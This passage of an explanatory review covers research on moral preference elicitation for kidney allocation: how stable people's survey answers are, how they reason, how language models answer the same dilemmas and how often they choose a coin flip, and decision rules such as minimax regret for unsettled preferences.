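With 400 answers from 20 people, the neural network did worse than random guessing, whether or not they could flip a coin. With 2,000 answers from 100 people, it had the best score in both groups. Its advantage was tiny when people had to choose a patient, but when they could flip a coin, it gave their actual answers a typical probability of 46%, compared with 42% for Min-δ. The network wasn't told who was answering, so its advantage must have come from patterns in the pairs of patients. Since that advantage was much larger when people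 could flip, the five models probably miss part of why people choose to flip.

For the panel, ordinary logit was only 0.02 behind the best methods when people could flip. It was further behind when people had to choose, but the limit on its weights may explain that gap, as it may for individuals.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts a randomly chosen person's next answer. When people have to pick an option, even a perfect forecast of an even split wouldn't show whether the panel's members disagreed with each other or were undecided.

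## Are people's answers stable, and do the models capture how they decide?

Most of the kidney surveys described so far asked each question once, so they would miss someone who favours patient A on Monday and patient B on Thursday. The usual models also assume that people decide by adding up weighted facts, which respondents may not do. Four studies by an overlapping group of researchers, most of them at Duke University, tested whether answers are stable, whether people decide as the models assume, or both.

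### The same questions for two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* reports two studies in which people judged 60 pairs of patients a day, five days a week, for two weeks. Most of the pairs were random, but six appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the facts shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers meant three of the six to be easy and three to be controversial.

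The first study recruited 30 people and described patients by decades of life gained, child dependents, drinking and past crimes. The second recruited 82 people and described patients by years of life gained, elderly dependents, waiting time, working hours after the transplant and obesity. It also showed each of the six pairs twice per session. Many people dropped out, so the results cover only the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

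The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient she chose more often. Someone who picks patient A eight times out of ten is 80% stable.

| Repeated pairs | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 99.0–99.5% | 99.0–99.6% |
| Meant to be controversial | 89.7–95.3% | 85.8–87.9% |

Only one of the first study's three "controversial" pairs really divided people, and answers to it were the least stable. Counting only pairs that did divide people, participants went against their usual choice in about 10–14% of their answers, whereas the paper's abstract says 10–18%. In the second study, only five of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to each of the six pairs.

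These percentages understate how often people contradict themselves. If someone chooses A 86% of the time, her answers on two random occasions will differ 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). The average across people is lower because some hardly ever changed their answers while others changed them often. The paper's means and standard deviations imply an average of roughly 17–20% for the controversial pairs in the second study.

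Carelessness explains little of this. People who clicked without reading would have contradicted themselves on the easy pairs too, and that almost never happened. In the second study, participants also had to confirm each choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. People didn't rush the answers that went against their usual choice, typically taking eight seconds over those and six over the others. The number of facts that differed between the patients wasn't a good predictor of inconsistency either, since one of the easy pairs differed on all five facts, just as the controversial pairs did.

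The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients were in utility, as estimated by a Bradley–Terry model fitted to each person's answers. The smaller the gap between the patients in a controversial pair, the less stable the person's answers were (rank correlation 0.54). This is partly circular, because the fit apparently included the repeated pairs, and splitting answers evenly on a pair pulls its fitted gap towards zero. But a later study left the repeated pairs out of the fit and still found the link.

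The researchers also doubt that a narrow majority means much when people's answers are this unstable. They give the example of a pair on which 52.9% of all answers favoured patient A. However, asking more people would help more than asking the same people again. With 52 participants, a single round of answers would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Knowing exactly how often each of those people favours A would only reduce the margin to about 11 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from who took part.

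### A change of view or noise

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a larger study with eight facts about each patient. They analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, held about two days apart on average. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. In two of these pairs, seven facts favoured one patient and one favoured the other. In another two, two facts favoured each patient and the other four were equal. In the last two, four facts favoured each patient.

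On average, people went against their usual choice 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair, and least often on the two lopsided pairs. A rate of 20% is high for this measure, because even someone who tossed a coin every time would go against their "usual" choice only about 34–38% of the time. With six to ten repetitions, one patient would normally be chosen more often by chance.

To separate a change of view from noise, Keswani and colleagues used all 60 answers from each session. They fitted a logistic model (the "ordinary logit" of earlier sections) to each person's answers in each session. They then compared the predictions of each person's models on the same 10,000 random pairs, correcting the agreement rate for chance. For example, if two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A person's models should be similar across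 sessions if their answers vary around a constant view, but not if their view changes.

The researchers split participants at the median on each measure:

| | Similar models | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Stable answers | 147 | 49 |
| Unstable answers | 55 | 153 |

People with stable answers came to rely more on the fact that mattered most to them. The 55 people whose answers were unstable but whose models stayed similar used many facts throughout and changed their weights little, which looks like noise around a constant view. The 153 people whose answers and models were both unstable seemed to weigh the facts quite differently from one session to the next.

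It's hard to say whether those 153 people really changed their views. Each session's model estimates eight weights from only sixty answers, so noise alone can make the models differ. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, the researchers simulated people who always followed the same rule, and models trained on different sessions still agreed on only about 89% of pairs, compared with 80% for real participants in the second study. The simulated rule simply ranked the facts and decided by the first one on which the patients differed. Models of a consistent person with a more complicated rule would probably agree less often. Keswani and colleagues also measure the shift in weights by adding up squared changes from session to session. That total can never fall, and it will rise fastest for people whose answers are noisiest, even if their views are constant.

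A better test is whether models disagree more when the sessions they come from are further apart. Models from sessions eight days apart should disagree more than models from sessions two days apart if people's views are changing gradually, but about equally if the differences are just noise. Keswani and colleagues found that disagreement did grow with time, though the correlation between agreement and the time gap was weak (−0.12). So some people probably did change their views, but we can't tell how many from the correlation.

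A decision system should not always follow a change in how people decide, even if the change lasts. People who came to use fewer facts may have worked out what mattered to them or tired of reading eight facts about each patient. Keswani and colleagues think a system should usually follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but they accept that it can't tell the two apart from choices alone.

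People with unstable preferences were also harder to predict. The researchers trained a neural-network version of the Bradley–Terry model on each person's answers. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. In the unstable group, errors also increased with time since training, and the increase was significant in three of four tests.

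Part of the gap between the groups is unavoidable. If someone goes against her usual choice 20% of the time, a model that always predicts her usual choice will be wrong 20% of the time, however well it represents her views. The comparison is also somewhat circular, since the researchers put people in the unstable group partly because simple models of their answers disagreed.

### Undecided, careless or learning?

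Suppose someone sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses patient A five times and patient B five times. Her stability score would be 50% in both papers, the lowest possible. But if she chose A in the first five sessions and B in the last five, she probably changed her mind once. If she had no settled view, we'd expect her to switch about five times. The stability score ignores the order of her answers, which is evidence about whether she was learning.

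Repeating a pair within a session would also help. Someone who is learning should contradict herself more often between sessions than within one, while a careless or undecided person should do so about equally often. Memory complicates this comparison, since people may recognise a pair they saw ten minutes ago. Keswani and colleagues and the second study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* both have the data to make it, but their stability scores combine repeats within and between sessions.

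Easy pairs can then separate careless people from undecided ones, as they did above. But a person who keeps changing her answers only on hard pairs could still have a weak preference that noise sometimes reverses, be indifferent, or be unable to compare the patients. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* argues that an indifferent person's answers can vary while her way of deciding stays the same.

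None of the repeated surveys let people decline to choose. A better design would repeat each pair within and between sessions and offer a coin toss as an answer. It would also sometimes repeat a pair with one patient slightly improved, to help separate indifference from incomparability. Someone who chose the coin toss every time would count as perfectly stable, even if forced choices might have made their answers look very unstable.

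### How people explain their choices

Researchers can also ask people why they choose as they do. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* reports interviews with 20 American adults, who explained their decisions aloud. Everyone judged a pair tailored to them and the same two additional pairs, on which many people had changed their answers in the earlier research.

Half of the participants applied thresholds or otherwise transformed the facts before using them. Three considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one of them explained that a parent's death causes enormous suffering whether it leaves one child or two. Some ignored waiting time until it approached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others ignored differences between the patients that seemed small.

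The weights also shifted with the context. Two participants thought dependents mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were otherwise similar. When the choice was hard, eight people decided by a single fact and four added up points for each patient. Many said that assigning weights best described their method, but they could say only which facts weighed more, not by how much.

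Four people changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours shouldn't matter, then began to use them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. Six expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and some of them wanted more information about the patients. One participant called a choice really difficult and explained, "in a spot of indecisiveness, I went with the amount of years". A survey would have recorded this as an ordinary preference for the patient with more years to gain, without showing the indecision.

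Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, and 17 wanted caution and substantial human oversight. One liked the idea of following a fairly programmed computer because it would spare them the guilt of deciding. Another worried that an AI wouldn't rank priorities the way they did.

People's explanations are an imperfect guide to how they decide. Talking through a choice may change it, and people may not know their own reasons. When Keswani and colleagues asked participants to rate each fact's influence, those with the most stable answers tended to rate more facts as important than seemed to affect their choices, though the difference between groups was borderline significant.

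### Editing the facts before adding them up

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built habits like these into a model with two stages. It first "edits" each fact, which means turning it into a number of points by a rule learned from the person's choices. Then it adds up each patient's points to get a utility, which goes into the Bradley–Terry formula as usual:

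utility = h₁(age) + h₂(drinks) + h₃(dependents)

In ordinary logit, each editing rule h is a straight line, so every extra dependent adds the same number of points. Here a rule can have any shape, as long as it doesn't switch between rising and falling. The points for one fact can also depend on another. For example, a person may care about years of life gained only when the patient has no dependents.

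Suppose someone gives a patient 0.8 points for having any dependents, regardless of how many. She chooses a patient with one dependent over an otherwise identical patient with none 69% of the time, but has no preference between a patient with two dependents and one with one. A linear model that gives 0.4 points per dependent predicts that she will choose the patient with more dependents 60% of the time in both cases.

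Cousins and colleagues derive this kind of model from a few assumptions. Swapping the patients' positions must not affect the choice. The chance of choosing A over C must follow from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C. Every probability must occur for some pair of patients, and the effect of changing two facts must follow from the effect of changing each one alone. They prove that anyone who satisfies these assumptions chooses as if she scored each fact separately, added up each patient's scores, and used some S-shaped curve to turn the difference between the totals into a probability. On the Bradley–Terry curve, for example, a 73% chance of choosing A over B means that A's total is 1 higher than B's. If the chance of choosing B over C is also 73%, A's total is 2 higher than C's, and the chance of choosing A over C is 88%.

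The second assumption, about A, B and C, rules out incomparability. If a person can't compare A with B, and C is a slightly worse version of A, she may pick A over B about half the time and B over C about half the time, yet always pick A over C. No model that makes this assumption can predict that pattern. So the model can represent unusual ways of scoring patients, but it still assumes that each person gives each patient a single score.

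The researchers tested it on 15 people from the first study in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* and 40 from the second. They also simulated five people who followed rules like those the interviewees had described. They fitted a separate model to each person using 70% of that person's answers, then tested it on the rest. The table shows the average share of test answers that each kind of model predicted correctly.

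| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Logistic | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Bradley–Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

With real people, the two-stage model was at most one point better than the logistic model. It was four points better with simulated people, whom the researchers had programmed to use thresholds and similar rules. Its large lead over Bradley–Terry in the second study is puzzling, because an ordinary logistic model is itself a Bradley–Terry model. The logistic and Bradley–Terry results presumably differ because of how the researchers set up the two models, so the logistic model is the fairer comparison.

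For one participant in the first study, the two-stage model predicted 78% of answers correctly, the logistic model 76% and the tree 70%. The two-stage model's fitted rules suggest that this person gave much more weight to a first dependent than to a second, and considered years of life gained only for patients without dependents. This is a plausible way to decide, but the model's two-point lead over the logistic model is weak evidence that the person decided this way, because accuracy varied by four or five points depending on which answers the researchers held back for testing. Cousins and colleagues say the model's interpretability still needs testing with users.

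### Is accurate prediction enough?

A logistic model may predict people's choices almost as well as one that imitates their reasoning. Cousins and colleagues accept predictive accuracy alone for applications such as online recommendations, but not for medicine or sentencing, where people expect a decision to come with reasons. They add that nobody can check a kidney allocation against a correct answer, so users have to judge the model by how it decides.

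Accuracy may also not be precise enough to choose between these models. On the six repeated pairs in the second study, someone who knew every participant's usual choice could have predicted only 93% of the answers. If the random pairs were about as difficult, even a model that captured exactly how people decide would score only slightly higher than the models that score 89% and 90%.

Models that predict survey answers about equally well can still disagree about patients unlike those in the survey. For example, the person described earlier, who gives 0.8 points for having any dependents, might also subtract 0.04 points for each year of a patient's age. She compares a 30-year-old who has one dependent with a 65-year-old who has five. Both have dependents, so only age affects her choice. She favours the younger patient by 1.4 points and chooses them 80% of the time. The straight-line model adds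 1.6 points for the older patient's four extra dependents, so it predicts that she will favour that patient by 0.2 points. If no patient in the survey had more than two dependents, the test answers would do little to reveal this mistake.

People can also agree on how a fact should count, but for different reasons, and then disagree when circumstances change. Some interviewees counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney. Others thought that patients who had ignored warnings were partly responsible for their illness. The surveys gave only the number of drinks before diagnosis, so both groups would favour the lighter drinker. But if a heavy drinker has since been sober for ten years, the first group has little reason to count the drinking against that patient, while the second may still do so. A model fitted to the original answers can't predict this split,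 even if it predicts those answers accurately.

Prediction is probably good enough when the patients resemble those in the survey and people find the choice easy. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* concludes that a single survey may be adequate where preferences are clear, but that policies on matters as serious as kidney allocation shouldn't rest on studies that never check whether answers change. Even that check wouldn't identify every undecided person. The interviewee who fell back on years of life gained might do so every time, and a model could predict that choice perfectly without showing that it had been hard to make.

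## Do language models hesitate where people do?

The preference models described so far learned from people's answers about kidneys. Large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mostly from ordinary text, but they will also say who should get a kidney when asked. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, first posted in 2025, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) put questions from the kidney surveys to nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3.

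### The same questions, many times over

The team took its questions from three earlier surveys. It used 14 pairs from the smaller study in *Indecision Modeling*, Freedman and colleagues' 28 pairs, and the easy and controversial pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. In nine of the *Indecision Modeling* pairs, the patients differ in only one fact.

Each prompt listed the possible answers and the facts about both patients. For the first two sets, the models first received the description of kidney transplants that people had read, and their earlier answers stayed in the conversation. A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can vary. The team ran the 14 questions 60 times on each model, and the other two sets 30 times.

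People chose against the majority in 17.3% of their answers to the 14 questions, compared with 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) for the models. For the models, "majority" seems to mean each model's own most common answer, because calculating the percentages that way from the appendix's detailed results gives nearly all the reported figures. The percentages therefore measure how consistent a model was, and a model could score close to zero while disagreeing with most people.

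The models usually sided with most people when the patients differed only in age or drinking. They did so less reliably when the patients differed in number of dependents, and Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to favour the patient with fewer. Every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two of Freedman and colleagues' eight patients, but the order of the middle four varied. People generally put age ahead of drinking, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced people's full ranking. The two DeepSeek models favoured the younger patient regardless of the other facts, and Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash likewise favoured the lighter drinker.

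The third set gave a similar result. Models agreed with people on the easy pairs, but on several controversial ones most models favoured the patient most people had rejected. Models gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. Disagreeing with a majority matters less when the majority is 53%, as it was on one of the pairs in the original study.

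A model's priorities could also change with the format. When the team removed the earlier questions and answers from the conversation, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking first to putting age first. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that moral answers can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), five models repeatedly judged which of two moral violations was worse, and often no single ranking of the values could explain their choices, even allowing for error. So a model may give the same answer 60 times without having a settled order of priorities.

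### One model against a crowd

One model's 60 answers all come from the same source, so it would be fairer to compare them with one person's repeated answers than with the answers of 60 people, who can disagree with one another. The repeated surveys in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* give a rough benchmark. If the nine single-fact questions are like the easy pairs there and the other five are like the controversial ones, one person would go against her usual choice in about 2–6% of answers. Most of the models fall in or near that range, so we can't conclude from these figures that they are more rigid than a person.

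Dickerson and colleagues reply that they aren't treating a model as a population. A single deployed system may answer the same kind of question many times, so they want to know whether its answers match the spread of human judgement.

The difference matters because if 100 doctors with varied views each decided one such case, about 17 kidneys would go to the less popular patient, whereas almost none would if the doctors all followed one model. But the model shouldn't necessarily imitate this spread. A model that gave the less popular patient the kidney at random 17% of the time would match the split even if nobody wanted a lottery.

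The objection is much weaker against the results on indecision, because a single person can be undecided. Most participants in the larger kidney study were undecided at least once.

### Offering the models a coin

When the team added the option "Flip a coin" to the 14 questions, the models rarely chose it. People in the original study chose it in about 30% of their answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models, but much less often than people did.

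The models might have chosen indecision more often if the option had given a reason instead of a coin flip, so the team tried four replacements: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". The wording somewhat affected Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but indecision stayed rare. None of the four quite fits a person who can't weigh one patient's youth against another's children, so incomparability remains untested.

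Three models flipped slightly more often when the conversation didn't include their earlier answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro flipped every time on two questions in which the patients differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 did so on one. People also flipped most often over a small difference in drinking. The team then raised the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random. At the highest setting, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped almost every time, but they were producing gibberish, so those flips don't indicate moral doubt.

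### Training on people's coin flips

Dickerson and colleagues next tried fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. For each group of 132 people in the larger kidney study, they used 30 of each person's answers for training, or 3,960 in total, and the other 10 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test answers each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Forced choice, before | Forced choice, after | Coin allowed, before | Coin allowed, after |
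|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Small neural network | – | 76.6 | – | 66.6 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Fine-tuning helped every model, but the best, Qwen-3-14B, only matched a small neural network trained only on these answers. Any knowledge of kidneys and fairness from the language models' original training gave them no visible advantage here.

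The fine-tuned models learned to flip the coin, which none of them had done before. However, more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate.

These two figures are weaker evidence than they look. Before fine-tuning, the models never flipped the coin, and their average accuracy was 56% under forced choice and 43% when the coin was an option. If they were equally good in both conditions at predicting the answers that named a patient, people must have flipped in roughly a quarter of their answers. Suppose a quarter of people flip on every pair, and a model also flips a quarter of the time. The model would match the group's flip rate on every pair, but 75% of its flips would fall where the person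 chose a patient, and it would miss 75% of people's flips, because it has no information about who is answering.

A perfect model of the group would do better than that if some pairs produce far more flips than others, but it would still miss many flips. A more informative test would compare how often people and models flip on each kind of pair.

Another experiment suggests that who is answering matters a lot. The team fitted a separate small neural network to 20 answers from each person. These networks predicted 76% of the person's other answers when the coin was allowed, about ten points more than the network trained on everyone, though the comparison is rough because the training and test answers were split differently. The same information helped language models less. When the team put a person's 20 answers in the prompt and asked for the other 20, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 48% to 44%,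 while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 47% to 54%.

### Newer models prefer a lottery

Three members of the team later tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found almost the reverse. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) described two kidney patients who were identical except that patient B used to smoke, drink heavily or take drugs. The doctor expected both patients to do equally well. The models could choose patient A, patient B or "decide randomly".

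The models chose the random option in 82.6% of trials. Of the people who had answered the same question in an earlier study, 67.6% chose patient A and 3.2% chose B, so about 29% chose the random option. People had chosen the coin flip about as often in the first kidney study, whereas the models had hardly ever chosen it.

Hosseini and colleagues attribute the contrast to the questions. Many people accept age and dependents as reasons for giving someone a kidney, but here the only difference was past behaviour with no medical consequences. On a seven-point scale, the models' average agreement that deciding on that basis would be unfair was 5.6, compared with 3.9 for people. The researchers also examined the reasoning that five models wrote out. In 97% of the cases where a model had rated B as highly responsible and still chose randomly, the reasoning described B as responsible but set this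 aside for the sake of fairness. This figure comes from a fairly crude keyword search, and the reasoning a model writes isn't necessarily what led to its answer.

If the explanation is right, these models had a definite preference for a lottery and weren't undecided, like the survey participants who may have flipped a coin because they thought it was fair. But the lottery may not explain everything. In a test, five models chose the third option 79% of the time when it read "decide randomly" and 59% of the time when it read "decline to choose", which involves no lottery. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose it every time under every wording. The models also chose it less often when each question came in a separate conversation (64%, down from 83%), so part of the effect came from answering many similar questions in a row.

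It is also unclear how much the newer models contributed. Only Llama 3.3 appears in both studies, and the questions changed along with the other models. Running GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 on the original 14 questions, with the coin, would separate the effect of the models from that of the questions.

### Holding back on other questions

Outside kidney allocation, recent models seldom avoid a moral choice when a prompt gives them two options. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) measured how often models refused or gave invalid answers to dilemmas. When the researchers posed the dilemmas directly, the rate was 0.2% or less for Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. It was 17% for Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller and older model. These prompts had no "undecided" option, so the rates were low partly because the models followed the format. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond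 Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) tested fifteen models, and their choices changed substantially when each dilemma also included a compromise and a reframed option.

Models also tend to understate disagreement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment by Takemoto that gave models the Moral Machine's crash dilemmas. Larger models agreed with people overall, but their preferences were nearly absolute where people's were milder. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models matched people's judgements of real-life dilemmas when people agreed with each other, but missed the range of views when people disagreed.

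Sometimes models are cautious where people aren't. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compared models' advice with people's replies to online posts, many of them about whether to leave a partner. The models were less likely than people to recommend leaving, and the gap was largest on the posts where people agreed most, including clear cases of abuse. So a model that held back more often would not necessarily hold back where people do.

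Research on abstention, where a model declines to answer, mostly concerns questions with a missing fact or a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions and found that even models trained to reason at length struggled to abstain. A small share of its questions are moral dilemmas, which *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) lists as "inherently subjective". In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025), reasoning models often showed signs of recognising that a question had no answer but answered it anyway.

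*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found a pattern of internal activity in two small models that controls whether they decline to answer questions about human values. Developers may be able to make a model abstain more often by strengthening such a pattern, but the model would still need to learn which questions people find hard.

Medical tests of recent models usually don't measure whether a model is undecided when clinicians are. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), for example, compared needless care with missed care, the two errors in the threshold rule for bail and treatment. It found that most models did about as well as clinicians on basic triage decisions, such as whether a patient needs to be seen in person.

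### When an undecided person asks a chatbot

A confident answer probably has the most influence on people who are undecided. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma changed people's judgements whether or not it came with reasons. The researchers attribute this influence to the dilemma itself rather than to the quality of the chatbot's arguments. Similarly, participants in *A moral Turing test* favoured AI judgements more strongly when the scenarios were complex, largely without realising it.

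In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants at first preferred AI advice for only 27% of dilemmas, but this rose to 47% once they had seen how good GPT-4's advice was. Good advice on easy dilemmas could therefore lead people to trust a model on contested ones, where its advice is least likely to reflect their priorities.

Dickerson and colleagues warn that models that rarely defer may push people into decisions where they would otherwise hesitate, but the team did not test this. An experiment could take people who had chosen to flip a coin between two patients and show them the same recommendation in either a confident or a doubtful tone. If the confident version persuaded more of them, the difference would be due to tone.

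The newer models can lead to the opposite mistake. A doctor who thinks a patient's past drinking should count may see that the model also assigns responsibility to the patient and expect its recommendation to reflect that, but the model will probably recommend a lottery.

Chatbot advice can also distort the data that later systems learn from. Suppose a respondent would have flipped a coin between two patients who differ by one drink, but she first asks a chatbot and follows its advice to choose the one who drinks less. The survey records her answer as an ordinary preference, and a model fitted to it will treat the chatbot's choice as hers.

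## What should a system do when people have no settled preference?

An employer wants software to recommend one of three candidates for a job. The interview panel has scored them on skill and teamwork, but agrees only that skill should get between 30% and 70% of the weight, with teamwork getting the rest.

| Candidate | Skill | Teamwork | Total if skill has 30% | Total if skill has 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
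| X | 8 | 1 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Z | 4 | 3 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The software can rule out Z, because Y has a higher total at every weight in the range. Whether X or Y is better depends on w, the weight on skill. X's total is 8w + (1 − w), or 1 + 7w, while Y's is always 5, so X is better if skill deserves more than 4/7 of the weight, about 57%, and Y is better if it deserves less.

The software could return both names, pick the one that risks the smaller mistake, or ask the panel more questions. It could also draw lots, apply a tie-break that someone wrote in advance, or hand the decision to a person.

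### Returning both names

The software can return both names and show that the choice depends on whether skill deserves more than 57% of the weight. This adds nothing to the preferences the panel has stated, and it shows the panel exactly what it has to settle. By Amartya Sen's standard, either candidate is good enough to choose, because the panel prefers nobody else to X or to Y.

But someone still has to choose from the list, which may be long. In the larger kidney study, software that ruled out a patient only when the other was ahead on every fact would usually have returned both patients, so the surgeon would still have to decide who gets the kidney.

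### The smallest worst-case regret

If the software must name one person, it can make the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) defines the regret of a decision as what the user loses by taking it instead of the decision that is best for her. The software doesn't know her utility function, so for each choice it finds the largest regret under any function that is still possible.

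Choosing X would lead to the most regret if skill deserved only 30% of the weight. X would then total 3.1 and Y 5.0, a regret of 1.9. Choosing Y would lead to the most regret if skill deserved 70%. X would then total 5.9 and Y 5.0, a regret of 0.9. The rule picks Y because its maximum regret is smaller, although nobody on the panel has said they prefer Y.

The argument for the rule is that Y's total is at most 0.9 below the best, whichever weight in the range turns out to be right. *UCP-Networks* (2013) also notes that the rule supports a decision when no option is dominant. A simpler rule, maximin, picks the option with the highest worst-case total, which is also Y here. But in the simulations in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), choosing by regret left users much closer to their best option than maximin did.

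One problem is that the ends of the range alone determine the choice, even if they are very unlikely. If one panel member insisted that skill might deserve as much as 85%, Y's worst-case regret would rise to 1.95 and the rule would switch to X.

The result can also depend on a candidate who doesn't get the job. Suppose V applies, with 10 for skill and 0 for teamwork. If skill has 70% of the weight, V's total is 7.0, which raises Y's worst-case regret to 2.0. V's worst-case regret is also 2.0, because V's total falls to 3.0 if skill has only 30% of the weight. X's worst-case regret is still 1.9, so X gets the job. If V then withdraws, the job goes to Y.

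The choice of units can change the rule's recommendation even when the facts and the public's views stay the same. In the bail example, the public put r, the harm of a needless detention relative to a wrongful release, between 1 and 10. For a defendant with a 70% risk, if a wrongful release counts as 1, the expected harm is 0.3r for detention and 0.7 for release. Release is then at most 0.4 worse than detention (when r is 1), while detention is up to 2.3 worse than release (when r is 10), so the rule recommends release. If a needless detention counts as 1 instead, the expected harm is 0.3 for detention and 0.7/r for release. Release is still at most 0.4 worse, but detention is now at most 0.23 worse, so the rule recommends detention.

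Regret also presupposes that the panel has a true weight that the software hasn't found. If the members have no exchange rate between skill and teamwork, it isn't clear what they would lose.

### Asking questions that could change the decision

Worst-case regret can also help a system decide whether to ask more questions. According to *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), a system can keep asking until the possible loss is acceptably small or further questions become too burdensome.

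The panel has just failed to choose between X and Y, so asking again is unlikely to help. It may still be able to compare two imaginary candidates, one with 6 for skill and 3 for teamwork, the other with 4 and 6. Their weighted totals are equal if skill has 60% of the weight. If the panel prefers the first, skill should have more than 60%, and X is the better choice. If it prefers the second, skill should have less, and Y's total is at most 0.2 below X's. A pair that tied at 40% would be less useful, because a panel that put skill above 40% could still lose nearly as much as before by choosing wrongly between X and Y.

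*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a method for choosing about ten questions, few enough not to tire people. For each possible question, the software works out what it would recommend after each answer and how bad that recommendation could still be. It then asks the question that leaves the best worst-case recommendation even if the person gives the least helpful answer. Most earlier methods tried to learn a person's weights as precisely as possible, whether or not the extra precision would improve the recommendation.

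Vayanos and colleagues, including McElfresh, developed the method with homeless services in Los Angeles in mind. More than 66,000 people there were homeless on any given night, and only 22,769 housing units became available over the previous year. Officials agreed that the existing way of matching people to housing didn't serve particular policy goals. The team thought officials could choose between two policies but would find it very hard to say how they weighed efficiency against fairness in general.

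In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk*, Johnston, Blessenohl and colleagues, including Vayanos, (2023) tested the method on 193 people. Participants compared policies for giving critical-care beds to COVID-19 patients, answering ten questions chosen by the method and ten chosen at random. The software recommended a policy from each set of answers, and participants said which recommendation they preferred. Of the 155 who had a preference, 94 chose the recommendation based on the method's questions and 61 chose the other. Both recommendations maximised worst-case utility, so the result supports the method's way of choosing questions but is not evidence for using worst-case utility to choose policies.

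The experiment is less informative about undecided people. Participants had to pick one of two policies or answer "indifferent", which they chose 9% of the time. The method treats that answer as meaning that the two policies are almost equal in utility. If the hiring panel gave that answer about X and Y, the software would set the weight on skill close to 57%. It would then rank a candidate with 9 for skill and 1 for teamwork above Y, though a panel that couldn't compare X with Y might not be able to compare this candidate with Y either.

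Asking more questions should help people who have a preference they haven't expressed, or who can form one with practice, as Dhar's participants seem to have done. But it may also lead someone who has no settled view of how much of one thing to give up for another to make one up to finish the survey.

### The case for drawing lots

A lottery can have a lower worst-case expected regret than choosing either candidate outright. If the software gives Y a 68% chance of the job and X a 32% chance, the expected regret is at most about 0.61, compared with 0.9 for choosing Y. But this is an average, and the regret could still be 1.9 if X wins the draw.

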